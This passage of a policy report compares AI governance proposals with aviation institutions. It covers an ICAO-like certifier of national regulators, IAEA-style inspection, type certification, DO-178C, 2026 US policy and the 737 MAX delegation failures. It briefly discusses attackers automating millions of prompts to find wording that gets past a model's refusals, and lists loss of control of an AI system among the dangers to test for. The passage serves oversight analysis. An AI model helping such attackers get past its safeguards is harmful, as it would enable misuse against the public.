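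The assessors conclude that Arland has the right law but does not enforce it. The IAIO would presumably allow time for corrections, as ICAO does. Arland's government is proud of the company and lets the deadline pass, so the IAIO withdraws the certificate.

The company can then no longer sell its model in the member states. If a firm in a certified country built medical software on the model, it has to replace the model or lose its export markets. Chip makers stop supplying Arland, including data centres there that followed every rule. Under the strong form, these restrictions take effect without a new political decision in each member state. Arland can recover by making the company submit to an evaluation and showing that its regulator will require one next time, or by inviting the IAIO to monitor its firms directly.

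However, the IAIO could not recall the model. If the company had published the weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model), anyone who had downloaded them could keep using them, in Arland or elsewhere.

### Models and their output cross borders unseen

AI models don't pass through border checks as airliners do. A company might use an uncertified model to write part of a program it sells, and the buyer may have no way to tell. Trager and colleagues describe how the timber trade handles a similar problem. Certified and uncertified planks look alike, so auditors trace certified wood through every company that handles it. Developers can attach tamper-resistant marks to digital files, but a company that wants to hide its use of a model has no reason to add them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, but their answer that export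 controls would have to evolve is rather inadequate for such a large problem.

The import ban could still affect businesses, because a company that sells access to a model needs contracts, payments and often a local office, all of which a regulator can restrict. The ban would do much less to stop a person who downloads free weights or a criminal who steals proprietary ones.

Export limits are easier to enforce because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the supply chain for advanced chips have only one to three companies, whereas each item on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Advanced chips also go out of date within a few years, so a state could not evade a ban for long by stockpiling them. Officials can therefore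 intervene at physical points in the chip supply chain, much as they can at airports, but the IAIO's import limits mostly lack such points.

### Whether states would agree to a standard, or to audits

The IAIO would need a minimum standard before it could certify any state. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) suggests that national laws still differ widely. It finds 127 prohibitions in its sample, mostly on manipulation, harm to children and violations of rights, where older laws already banned the underlying conduct. Only a handful of jurisdictions prohibit AI systems because of their capabilities. The IAIO would mainly be concerned with models capable of endangering public safety, so it would have little existing national law on which to base its standard.

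The same study attributes the differences mainly to the institutions each country started with, not to disagreement about what matters. This is mildly encouraging for the IAIO, which would let states reach the same standard by different legal routes. But some jurisdictions ban practices that others allow under conditions, and an international standard would have to accommodate both.

Trager, Kreps and Harack argue in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that the IAIO could start with agreement among "just a few major players". These founders would agree on standards and restrict trade with outsiders, which would give other states a reason to join. Trager and colleagues suggest holding a wider negotiation at the same time, because other states might be readier to compromise if a small group could go ahead without them. They admit that such a group would have less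 legitimacy among states that had no part in writing its rules.

The IAIO would also need the United States and China as members, but they have the least to fear from exclusion. The great powers share an interest in safe flights, but they are rivals in AI. According to the 2023 proposal, some might use the IAIO to learn about each other's most advanced firms.

As its main concession to powerful states, the IAIO could reserve seats on its governing board for the countries most advanced in AI, while keeping places for other states and independent experts. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. The IAIO could be a UN agency, a private non-profit organisation like the one that manages internet domain names, or a partnership between governments and private bodies. Harack considers it an advantage that the IAIO would not require a treaty. An article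 on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, compares four possible forms for a world AI organisation and favours an intergovernmental one with a role for experts and civil society.

Reserved seats might persuade the United States or China to join, but would give neither much reason to accept an unfavourable finding. The founders could begin with the United States and its allies, which together control most of the supply of advanced chips. These members would have leverage over smaller states, but China's developers would remain outside the organization.

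### Secrets, and what auditors could see without them

The firewall would not stop every leak, because the people who write technical standards need technical knowledge. Suppose a company finds a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computing power. A model that once took 10²⁴ operations would then take 10²³, so the IAIO should lower its threshold. But if the company's government explains why, it reveals to its rivals that such a method exists.

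Trager and colleagues suggest several ways around this. A regulator can estimate how efficient a company's methods are from the computing power it used and its models' test results, without seeing the methods themselves. A state could recommend a new threshold to the IAIO without giving its reasons, though other members might then be less willing to adopt it. The IAIO could also copy the IAEA, which limits foreign intelligence to a few staff, makes them sign non-disclosure agreements and lets governments brief its director privately. They do not expect these measures to solve the problem completely, but they argue that many useful standards, such as tests of whether a model will explain how to carry out a terrorist attack, reveal little sensitive information.

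The firewall also creates a problem that is probably more serious than leaks. ICAO's auditors can visit companies, but an IAIO assessor who could not enter an AI laboratory would depend largely on the regulator's files. Stronger protection for companies' secrets makes it harder for other states to judge from a certificate how carefully anyone examined the models.

### Compared with an agency that inspects companies

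The best-known alternative is an "IAEA for AI", whose inspectors would visit companies and data centres directly. OpenAI's leaders called for something similar in May 2023. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a later version by Robinson, who wanted immediate talks between the United States and China and a first agency under UN auspices by 2028.

Belfield's more detailed proposal is for an International AI Agency that would first check that companies had published the safety documents they promised. It would then monitor chips remotely, using cryptographic methods that do not reveal what the chips are computing, and might eventually inspect data centres. States that failed to comply could not import large numbers of advanced chips. He expects this to take a long time, because the IAEA did not have its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.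 He also thinks the agency is more likely to consist of US allies than to include China.

An inspectorate could check some of a national regulator's claims for itself. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the nuclear model transfers badly to AI. IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the people they inspect, but there is no comparable way to measure what an AI model can do. Belfield replies that training a frontier model requires a huge physical plant, whose chips and power supply inspectors can monitor. Both points seem right. An inspector could establish that a company has 100,000 chips and roughly how heavily it uses them, but would need other methods to find out whether the resulting model can help someone build a weapon.

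The IAEA's powers are also weaker than its reputation suggests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that it works by the consent of states and cannot enforce its findings alone. It can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action against itself or an ally. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) adds that Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered in 1991 partly through intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and that North Korea simply left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Trager and colleagues also point out that, under that treaty, the IAEA verifies the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI inspectorate would most need to examine the leading powers.

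The IAIO's member states would impose the trade restrictions themselves, which would bypass the Security Council. Belfield's agency would also bypass it, by controlling chips. The two designs differ mainly in who examines the companies. This difference is one of degree, because Belfield describes a spectrum and the IAIO would itself monitor firms for states that asked it to.

A mixture of the two designs may work better than either alone. National regulators could test the models, while an international body inspected chips and data centres directly. That body could then compare a regulator's files with an independent record of large training runs without learning how the models worked. Trager and colleagues suggest part of this arrangement, in which the IAIO could track who owns AI chips and where they are. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends testing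 such arrangements in exercises where experts look for ways to cheat. The experts would certainly find some, but cheating would be harder for a state that had to hide a large data centre as well as falsify its paperwork.

### The thresholds and assumptions in 2026

The example threshold of 10²⁴ operations was already low in 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March, and Belfield puts its training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times as much. He thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be possible by 2030 if the trend continued. Governments chose higher thresholds. Ansari (2026) reports in *Beyond Training* that the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ is in force, while the United States has revoked its order requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶.

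Raising the training threshold would bring the IAIO's first licence up to date, and the 2023 proposal anticipated occasional updates of this kind. The weakening link between training and capability is harder to fix, because developers can now get better results from a model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts during use. According to Ansari, a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in one design may take only 10²⁴ in another that does more computing during use. None of the regimes he surveys imposes obligations based on that computing. He concludes that training thresholds are still useful for picking out models to examine, but are not enough by themselves to regulate AI.

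The data-centre licence is now the more useful of the two, because it would require operators to report high-risk uses of frontier models as well as training. The 1,000-chip figure will represent more computing power as chips improve, but Trager and colleagues had already suggested counting operations per second instead. Neither licence would cover a small model run on a home computer.

The report's least accurate assumption has been that the leading AI states would adopt licensing, or something close to it, within a few years. The United States still has no federal regulator that licenses frontier models, so the IAIO would have no federal licensing system to certify there. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) cites a Connecticut law, signed in June 2026, that sets up a pilot programme for independent organisations to assess whether AI systems meet the state's safety objectives. The pilot may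 prove useful, but it covers only one state.

### Later views on copying ICAO

By March 2024, Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that the search for a single world body for AI had faded because the problems were too varied and relations between the main powers too difficult. It said many people now expected several overlapping institutions instead.

Microsoft, where two of the people who proposed the IAIO had worked, came to a similar view. Its *Global governance goals and lessons for AI* (2024) stresses that ICAO relies mainly on domestic enforcement. *Global Governance*, a Microsoft book of case studies that includes ICAO, concludes that asking which functions AI governance needs is more useful than asking which institution it should copy. On this view, a new body could borrow ICAO's way of setting standards without its audits, or the reverse. That is sensible, but ICAO's standards would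 probably achieve much less without audits and the threat of lost business.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems instead of states. Accredited private bodies would assess the systems, and existing international accreditation networks would help countries recognise one another's certificates. Companies would have a commercial reason to take part, since one assessment could open several markets. This approach needs less agreement between governments than the IAIO does. However, it would do little about a developer that can sell its models without a certificate, unless some government makes certification compulsory.

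The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) draws lessons for AI from the way ICAO and the IMO harmonise standards, investigate incidents and audit compliance. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, one of the IAIO proposal's twelve authors. The paper says, however, that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models", because AI's risks spread further and have less clear boundaries. It also notes that international rules take years to negotiate, while AI changes from month to month.

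The World Internet Conference paper differs most from the IAIO proposal on enforcement. The IAIO proposal included the option of starting with a small group of states and withholding chips from those that stayed outside. The World Internet Conference paper criticises export controls and the "small cliques" of states that write exclusive rules, and calls for a system centred on the United Nations. It would regularly assess states' compliance and let the results affect their international reputation. China would be much more likely to join a body on these terms than one whose founders began by denying it chips. But a bad assessment would harm a state less than a bad ICAO audit can, because the United States and Europe may follow ICAO's findings with restrictions on the state's airlines.

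## Type certification of aircraft and proposals to approve AI models the same way

An international body could certify a country's AI regulator, but that regulator would still have to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release. Aviation regulators make the equivalent decision through type certification, in which the manufacturer must show that its design meets the rules.

### How the FAA approved the Boeing 787

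Boeing applied for a type certificate for the 787 in March 2003 and received it in August 2011. The FAA and Boeing first had to settle the certification basis, which is the list of rules the design must meet. It normally consists of the airworthiness rules in force on the date of application, so the requirements do not keep changing during development. The FAA writes special conditions for unusual features that the rules do not cover. The 787 needed them for its large lithium-ion batteries, among other features.

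The FAA and Boeing then agreed how Boeing would show compliance with each rule, whether by calculation, inspection, laboratory test or flight test. The FAA lets the manufacturer's staff make many of the compliance findings on its behalf, a practice that drew heavy criticism after the two 737 MAX crashes.

For the safety analysis, engineers list the aircraft's functions, such as showing the pilots their airspeed, and work out what would happen if each one stopped or gave false information. They classify each result, called a failure condition, by how severe its effects could be. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how strictly developers must check any software involved.

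| Failure condition | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
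| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | No calculation needed | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

The engineers then work backwards from each serious condition to find every combination of faults that could cause it, and add up the probabilities. The design must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is.

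Tests check the analysis against real hardware. An airliner's structure must withstand one and a half times the highest load engineers expect in service, and Boeing bent the 787's wings to that load in 2010. Test pilots, including the FAA's own, then fly the aircraft to the limits of its permitted speeds and weights.

The type certificate covers only the design. The FAA must also approve the manufacturer's production system to make sure the factory builds aircraft that match the design, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate.

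If a dangerous fault appears later, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying the aircraft. In January 2013, after batteries on two 787s overheated within ten days of each other, it used one to ground the American 787s until Boeing had redesigned the battery installation. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two such events so early would have been about 1 in 20,000. Eight years of certification had not revealed a serious fault in one of the aircraft's new features, so the FAA's power to ground the fleet mattered as much as the original approval.

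### Where one in a billion comes from

Regulators derived the limit for catastrophic failures from the accident record. Past experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which left an allowance for all system failures of

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and shared the allowance equally among them:

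10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The limit of one in a billion therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. EASA acknowledges in its guidance that the assumed total of 100 such conditions was arbitrary. An aircraft with 500 of them, each just within the limit, would have five times the intended risk.

Regulators also chose the starting point, since they could have demanded a much better safety record than the one passengers already tolerated. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes the limit as a normative decision and compares it to a speed limit, which reflects how many road deaths a society will accept in exchange for mobility.

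### Why testing cannot demonstrate it

Suppose that failures occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). If the rate were 3/t, this chance would be e⁻³, or about 5%. So after t hours without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/t. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To demonstrate a rate below 10⁻⁹, the engineers would need

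t = 3 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

The test would take one aircraft about 342,000 years of flying day and night, or a thousand aircraft 342 years. A single failure during the test would mean starting again with an even longer one. The FAA requires at least 300 hours of reliability flying for an airliner with a new type of turbine engine. On their own, 300 hours without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below one in 100 hours.

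Regulators therefore rely mostly on analysis of the design. Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours and can do the job alone. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is well within the limit. The manufacturer can test the failure rate of one computer, because 100 units on test benches would accumulate the necessary 300,000 hours in about four months.

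The calculation holds only if the two computers fail independently. If only 1% of the failures have a shared cause, such as an overheated equipment bay, both computers will fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the limit. Much of the safety analysis is a search for such shared causes.

Software is the worst case for redundancy, because two computers running the same program share every error in it. Software also does not wear out. An error has no effect until particular inputs trigger it, and then it produces the same wrong result in every aircraft that receives those inputs. No one can reliably calculate the probability of an undiscovered error, so regulators examine how the developers wrote and checked the program.

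### What DO-178C requires

Manufacturers normally use the standard DO-178C for this. The American standards body RTCA published it in December 2011, a few months after the 787 was certified under the previous version. The five levels in the table determine how much evidence developers must produce. At level A they must meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the original developer must verify 30 of them. Level E, which might cover the film system, has no objectives.

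Many of the objectives concern traceability. Developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and each line of code back to a requirement. Code with no corresponding requirement counts as a problem even if it seems harmless.

Testers also have to show how much of the program their tests exercise. At level C, they must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program raises the spoilers only when the wheels are turning and the engines are idling, the testers need at least three cases: both conditions true, only the wheels turning, and only the engines idling.

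Levy and Perl repeat a claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178C. The record is impressive, but the claim excludes crashes like those of the 737 MAX, in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were dangerous. The standard gives good assurance that a program matches its specification, but less assurance that the specification is right.

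*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends DO-178C's documentation and outside checks as a model for AI developers. Records of training data, tests and decisions would help a regulator. But the regulator would learn almost nothing from applying DO-178C's rules on how much code the tests must exercise, because a single prompt can run nearly every line of the code that operates a language model. The model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and no developer can trace one of them back to a requirement.

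### Who has proposed an FAA for AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most explicit proposal on 10 June 2026, when he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "we should model AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration". His proposal would require developers to put frontier models through technical tests and audits, and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He had made a looser comparison in July 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that future models would resemble cars or airplanes and should pass safety tests before release.

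Anthropic (2026) gave the details in a policy framework published with the essay. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of an AI system, and automated research that could speed up the other three. An independent evaluator would get access to each developer's best models and unredacted risk report, and would publish a review.

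This is weaker than type certification in some respects. An aircraft may not enter service until the FAA approves it, whereas most of Anthropic's options would let a developer release a model unless the agency found a specific violation. The agency could then fine the company, stop it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict one already in use. Under one option it would have to ask a court first. Anthropic proposes these limits to protect against political abuse, which is a fair concern, but they also move the burden of proof from the developer to the regulator.

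The proposal still went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), which predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own lead. A company that already runs such tests would find the rules easier to meet than a newcomer would, although the revenue and spending thresholds exempt most newcomers.

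Others have called for licensing without taking the FAA as their model. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke licences. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues for mandatory vetting on the grounds that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, wants a new regulator that can investigate, make rules and impose penalties, but has not decided whether it should issue licences. None of the three explains how a regulator would establish that a model was safe, which is the part of the process that aviation has worked out in most detail.

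### How well the comparison holds

An airliner has a defined use. The 787's certificate covers flight within stated limits of weight, speed and altitude, and the FAA can check the design against those limits. A frontier model may write software and answer medical questions, and its developer cannot list everything that customers will try. Anthropic's proposal deals with this by testing only for four dangers. That makes the task manageable, but a model could pass and still give terrible medical advice, so approval would not show that it does its job safely, as FAA certification does for an aircraft.

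Aviation engineers also know a great deal about how aircraft fail, because investigators have studied crashes for a century. AI developers know of far fewer ways their models can fail, and they keep finding more. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes of wording made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests in 5–20% of cases, an inconsistency that engineers would not accept in an aircraft instrument.

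A more basic difference is that aircraft safety analysis treats failures, such as a broken bolt, as random, whereas a person who wants a model's help with a cyberattack will deliberately search for wording that gets it. If a model gives dangerous help once in a million attempts, an attacker who automates 10 million attempts can expect about ten successes.

An aircraft's design is stable, and the manufacturer needs approval for significant changes to it. AI companies may change the instructions, tools and safeguards around a model even more often than they replace the model itself. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that certification at a single point in time fails for systems that keep changing. Production approval, which checks that a manufacturer can build each aircraft to the approved design, would be much easier for AI because copies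 of a model are identical.

Regulators can measure harm in aviation because they know roughly how many hours airliners fly and how many crash. AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight hour, since a conversation may last a few seconds and an agent may work for days. Aviation regulators also derived limits from accident records, but there is no such record for the worst harms in Anthropic's list.

AI is easier to test for common faults than an aircraft is. By the rule of three, 3 million representative prompts without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below one in a million. A developer can run that many prompts without building a physical prototype, although it also needs a reliable way to recognise a bad answer. But it is difficult to make the prompts resemble real use, and attackers do not choose their prompts at random.

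Finally, aviation has agreed standards. An FAA engineer and a Boeing engineer may disagree about a test result, but both know which rule it concerns. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes no settled science for assessing frontier AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's plan for federal AI regulation, which gives much more detail on overriding state laws than on how to measure danger. Of all these gaps, this is probably the one governments could do most to close, since regulators and manufacturers had to write aviation's standards too.

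### Thresholds, safety cases and staged release

Supporters of AI certification can reply that a regulator need not copy every part of the aviation system. It can set a threshold for one danger at a time, such as how much a model may improve a novice's chances of making a biological weapon. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan finds that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in aviation, nuclear energy, food and medicines, whereas AI companies largely set their own loosely defined limits.

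A developer could then submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This resembles how Boeing combines analysis and tests. For example, a company might argue that its model cannot design a pathogen, that a filter would catch the design if the model produced one, and that staff would notice a user who kept trying. As with the two flight computers, the evaluator should ask whether the three protections could fail together, which may well happen if the filter is a copy of the same model.

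Staged release would add evidence from real use. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, describes how Anthropic confined its most capable model to a small group of cybersecurity partners in April 2026 and widened access in July, after the federal government had signed off. Early users can reveal faults that no test covered, and the company can still withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. However, users picked because the company trusts them will not show it what criminals would do with the model.

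Levy and Perl's proposal applies aviation's numerical limits to AI most directly. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions, ε, in which the system must meet it. The developer then estimates the actual failure rate by statistical sampling, without having to reveal how the model works.

The example is a car's emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. The testing software starts with a photograph and makes many random variations of it, with glare, scratches on the lens or electronic noise. For each variation, it records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, or can be converted to fit one, the software uses the curve to calculate how often the network would choose the wrong answer. It then averages the results over many photographs and adds a margin of error. The system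 passes if the resulting upper limit is no greater than δ.

On networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for an exact calculation, the sampling method came within 1% of the right answer. It took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. That is a useful result for narrow systems. But Levy and Perl set the braking system's limit at 10⁻⁹ per hour, as in aviation, and their own formula shows how hard that would be. To get the margin of error down to 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, the developer would need

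n = ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs

At a million photographs a second, this would take about 73,000 years. The bell curve does not really help, because a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the average, and an ordinary sample has no data that far out to show whether the curve still fits. For a limit of one in 1,000, the same formula gives 2.3 million photographs, which is quite practical.

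When researchers introduced random typing errors to test language models, the scores often failed the test for a bell curve, so the method could not give a formal guarantee. Its estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values. An error of that size is small enough for comparing two models, but it is more than a million times aviation's limit. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks and any conditions outside ε. They present the braking system as a proof of concept that still needs a trial on a real product.

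The method could therefore help a regulator certify a narrow system against a modest limit, and having to publish δ would force a useful debate about how much risk is acceptable. For a frontier model's most serious dangers, a regulator would have to rely on safety cases and expert attempts to defeat the safeguards, which would not produce a credible numerical estimate of the risk.

### US policy in December 2026

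No federal agency has to approve a frontier model before its release, but in the summer of 2026 the US government came close to running an approval system. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's most capable models in June and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes a letter from the Commerce Secretary that exempted a list of named organisations from needing an export licence. Officials could refuse, as the FAA can, but companies had no published standard to meet. The Institute for Law & AI objected that the government was using legally doubtful powers and gave the affected company no due process.

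Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reported that an executive order had told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before wider release. In May, the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) opposed talk of compulsory approval, arguing that such approval would hold AI back as it had held back promising medicines.

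OpenAI's plan, published on 3 June, would let a federal body evaluate models and recommend changes but not block a release, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI's Federal AI Blueprint*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed something between this and an agency like the FAA on 14 July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and which regulates them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

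AI companies would submit frontier models to the new body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. SiliconANGLE quotes Hassabis as saying that once the tests were shown to work, models would be "required to pass it to be deployed in the US market". The scheme would then amount to type certification by an industry-funded body, with a review of one month, compared with eight years for the 787.

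The administration was considering a similar plan that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) named the SEC as the watchdog's likely supervisor, while Gadinis wrote in September that the watchdog would report to a Treasury official.

Industry money would help pay for scarce experts, whom a government agency might struggle to hire. But the Council on Foreign Relations article compares the arrangement to that of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the firms whose products they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The article favors using money from neutral sources to pay for the standards, and industry money only for shared testing tools.

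Another argument for a FINRA-style body is that the president could not control it so easily. Gadinis notes that since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. Lawfare therefore relies on a non-profit board, whose members the president could not remove, to keep such a body independent. This is an advantage, but it does not rule out an FAA for AI. The FAA has long been part of a cabinet department, and its detailed published rules make it hard for a politician to approve an unsafe aircraft quietly. An AI agency without such rules would be much easier for politicians to pressure.

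The administration's main policy at the end of 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

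On 3 December the White House announced dates for these promises. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

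The accord borrows the idea of outside checks from industries such as aviation but does not include a regulator. Each company hires its own auditor, and no official can reject a model that the auditor objects to. Two weeks before the signing, Gadinis argued that AI auditors would need a common written standard to inspect against. Under the December timetable, the companies will choose their auditors a month before they have to settle their own minimum standards.

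## The Boeing 737 MAX and the risk of relying on the manufacturer

Under the White House Accord, each AI company will hire the auditor who checks it. Aviation regulators have for decades used a related arrangement, called delegation, in which a manufacturer's staff make findings for the regulator. The FAA relied heavily on Boeing's staff when it certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes later crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people.

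The most detailed official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and harshly criticized both Boeing and the FAA. Their main technical findings agree with those of the NTSB and of an international panel of regulators.

### One sensor and four seconds

The MAX updated a design that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than the previous model's and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable when its nose was very high. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

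MCAS depended on the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The MAX has two sensors that measure it, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down, and would do so again after the pilots had corrected it. The sensors stick out of the fuselage, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. The FAA's records since 2004 contained at least 216 reports of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

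Boeing had already built a safer version of the software for a military tanker, the KC-46. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick.

At first, MCAS on the MAX could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS work at low speeds too.

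Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation as a familiar fault, a runaway stabiliser, and respond within four seconds. FAA guidance contained a similar assumption, and the international panel could find no studies to support it. In 2012, one test pilot in a Boeing simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

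Because Boeing assumed that pilots would be well trained and react quickly, it also rated a runaway stabiliser as hazardous rather than catastrophic. If it had planned for slower pilots and chosen the higher rating, the rule on single failures would have barred it from relying on one sensor.

On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out what to do, and the crew cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain did not mention this in the maintenance log. The next day, another crew took off in the same aircraft, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after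 take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

Boeing shared the blame with others. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) explains that Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors. For example, a Florida repair company had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor, and the airline's maintenance staff missed the fault when they installed it. But sensors sometimes fail, and Boeing had designed an aircraft that a single faulty sensor could force into a dive.

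### Why the FAA delegates, and what it missed

Aviation authorities around the world delegate certification work to manufacturers, mainly because a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than any official does. The FAA has done so for more than 50 years. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers as representatives, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which let approved companies choose and manage their own representatives. The FAA wanted to delegate routine, low-risk work so that its specialists could concentrate on new or safety-critical designs. However, the programme also put Boeing's managers between the representatives and the FAA's engineers.

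By 2019 Boeing had about 1,500 representatives. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, or roughly one engineer for every 62 representatives. The FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the MAX in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. Over the next two months it also let Boeing approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS, approvals it had originally kept for itself.

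The FAA knew that MCAS existed but not how powerful or important it had become. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. On 30 March 2016, a few hours after its managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know that Boeing had made the system more powerful.

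Boeing replied to the committee that it had told the FAA about the expanded MCAS many times, and that FAA staff had seen it work in test flights. But the international panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), found that some certification documents did not describe the expansion. Information had also reached separate groups within the FAA in fragments. The FAA's certification files contained 88 "issue papers" on features of the MAX, none specifically on MCAS.

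In December 2015, one of Boeing's representatives asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS, and in 2016 raised the problem of repeated activations. The colleagues decided that no redesign was needed, and the representative did not tell the FAA. At least four representatives had received documents containing the ten-second result. According to the House committee, they did not pass on such information partly because no rule required them to.

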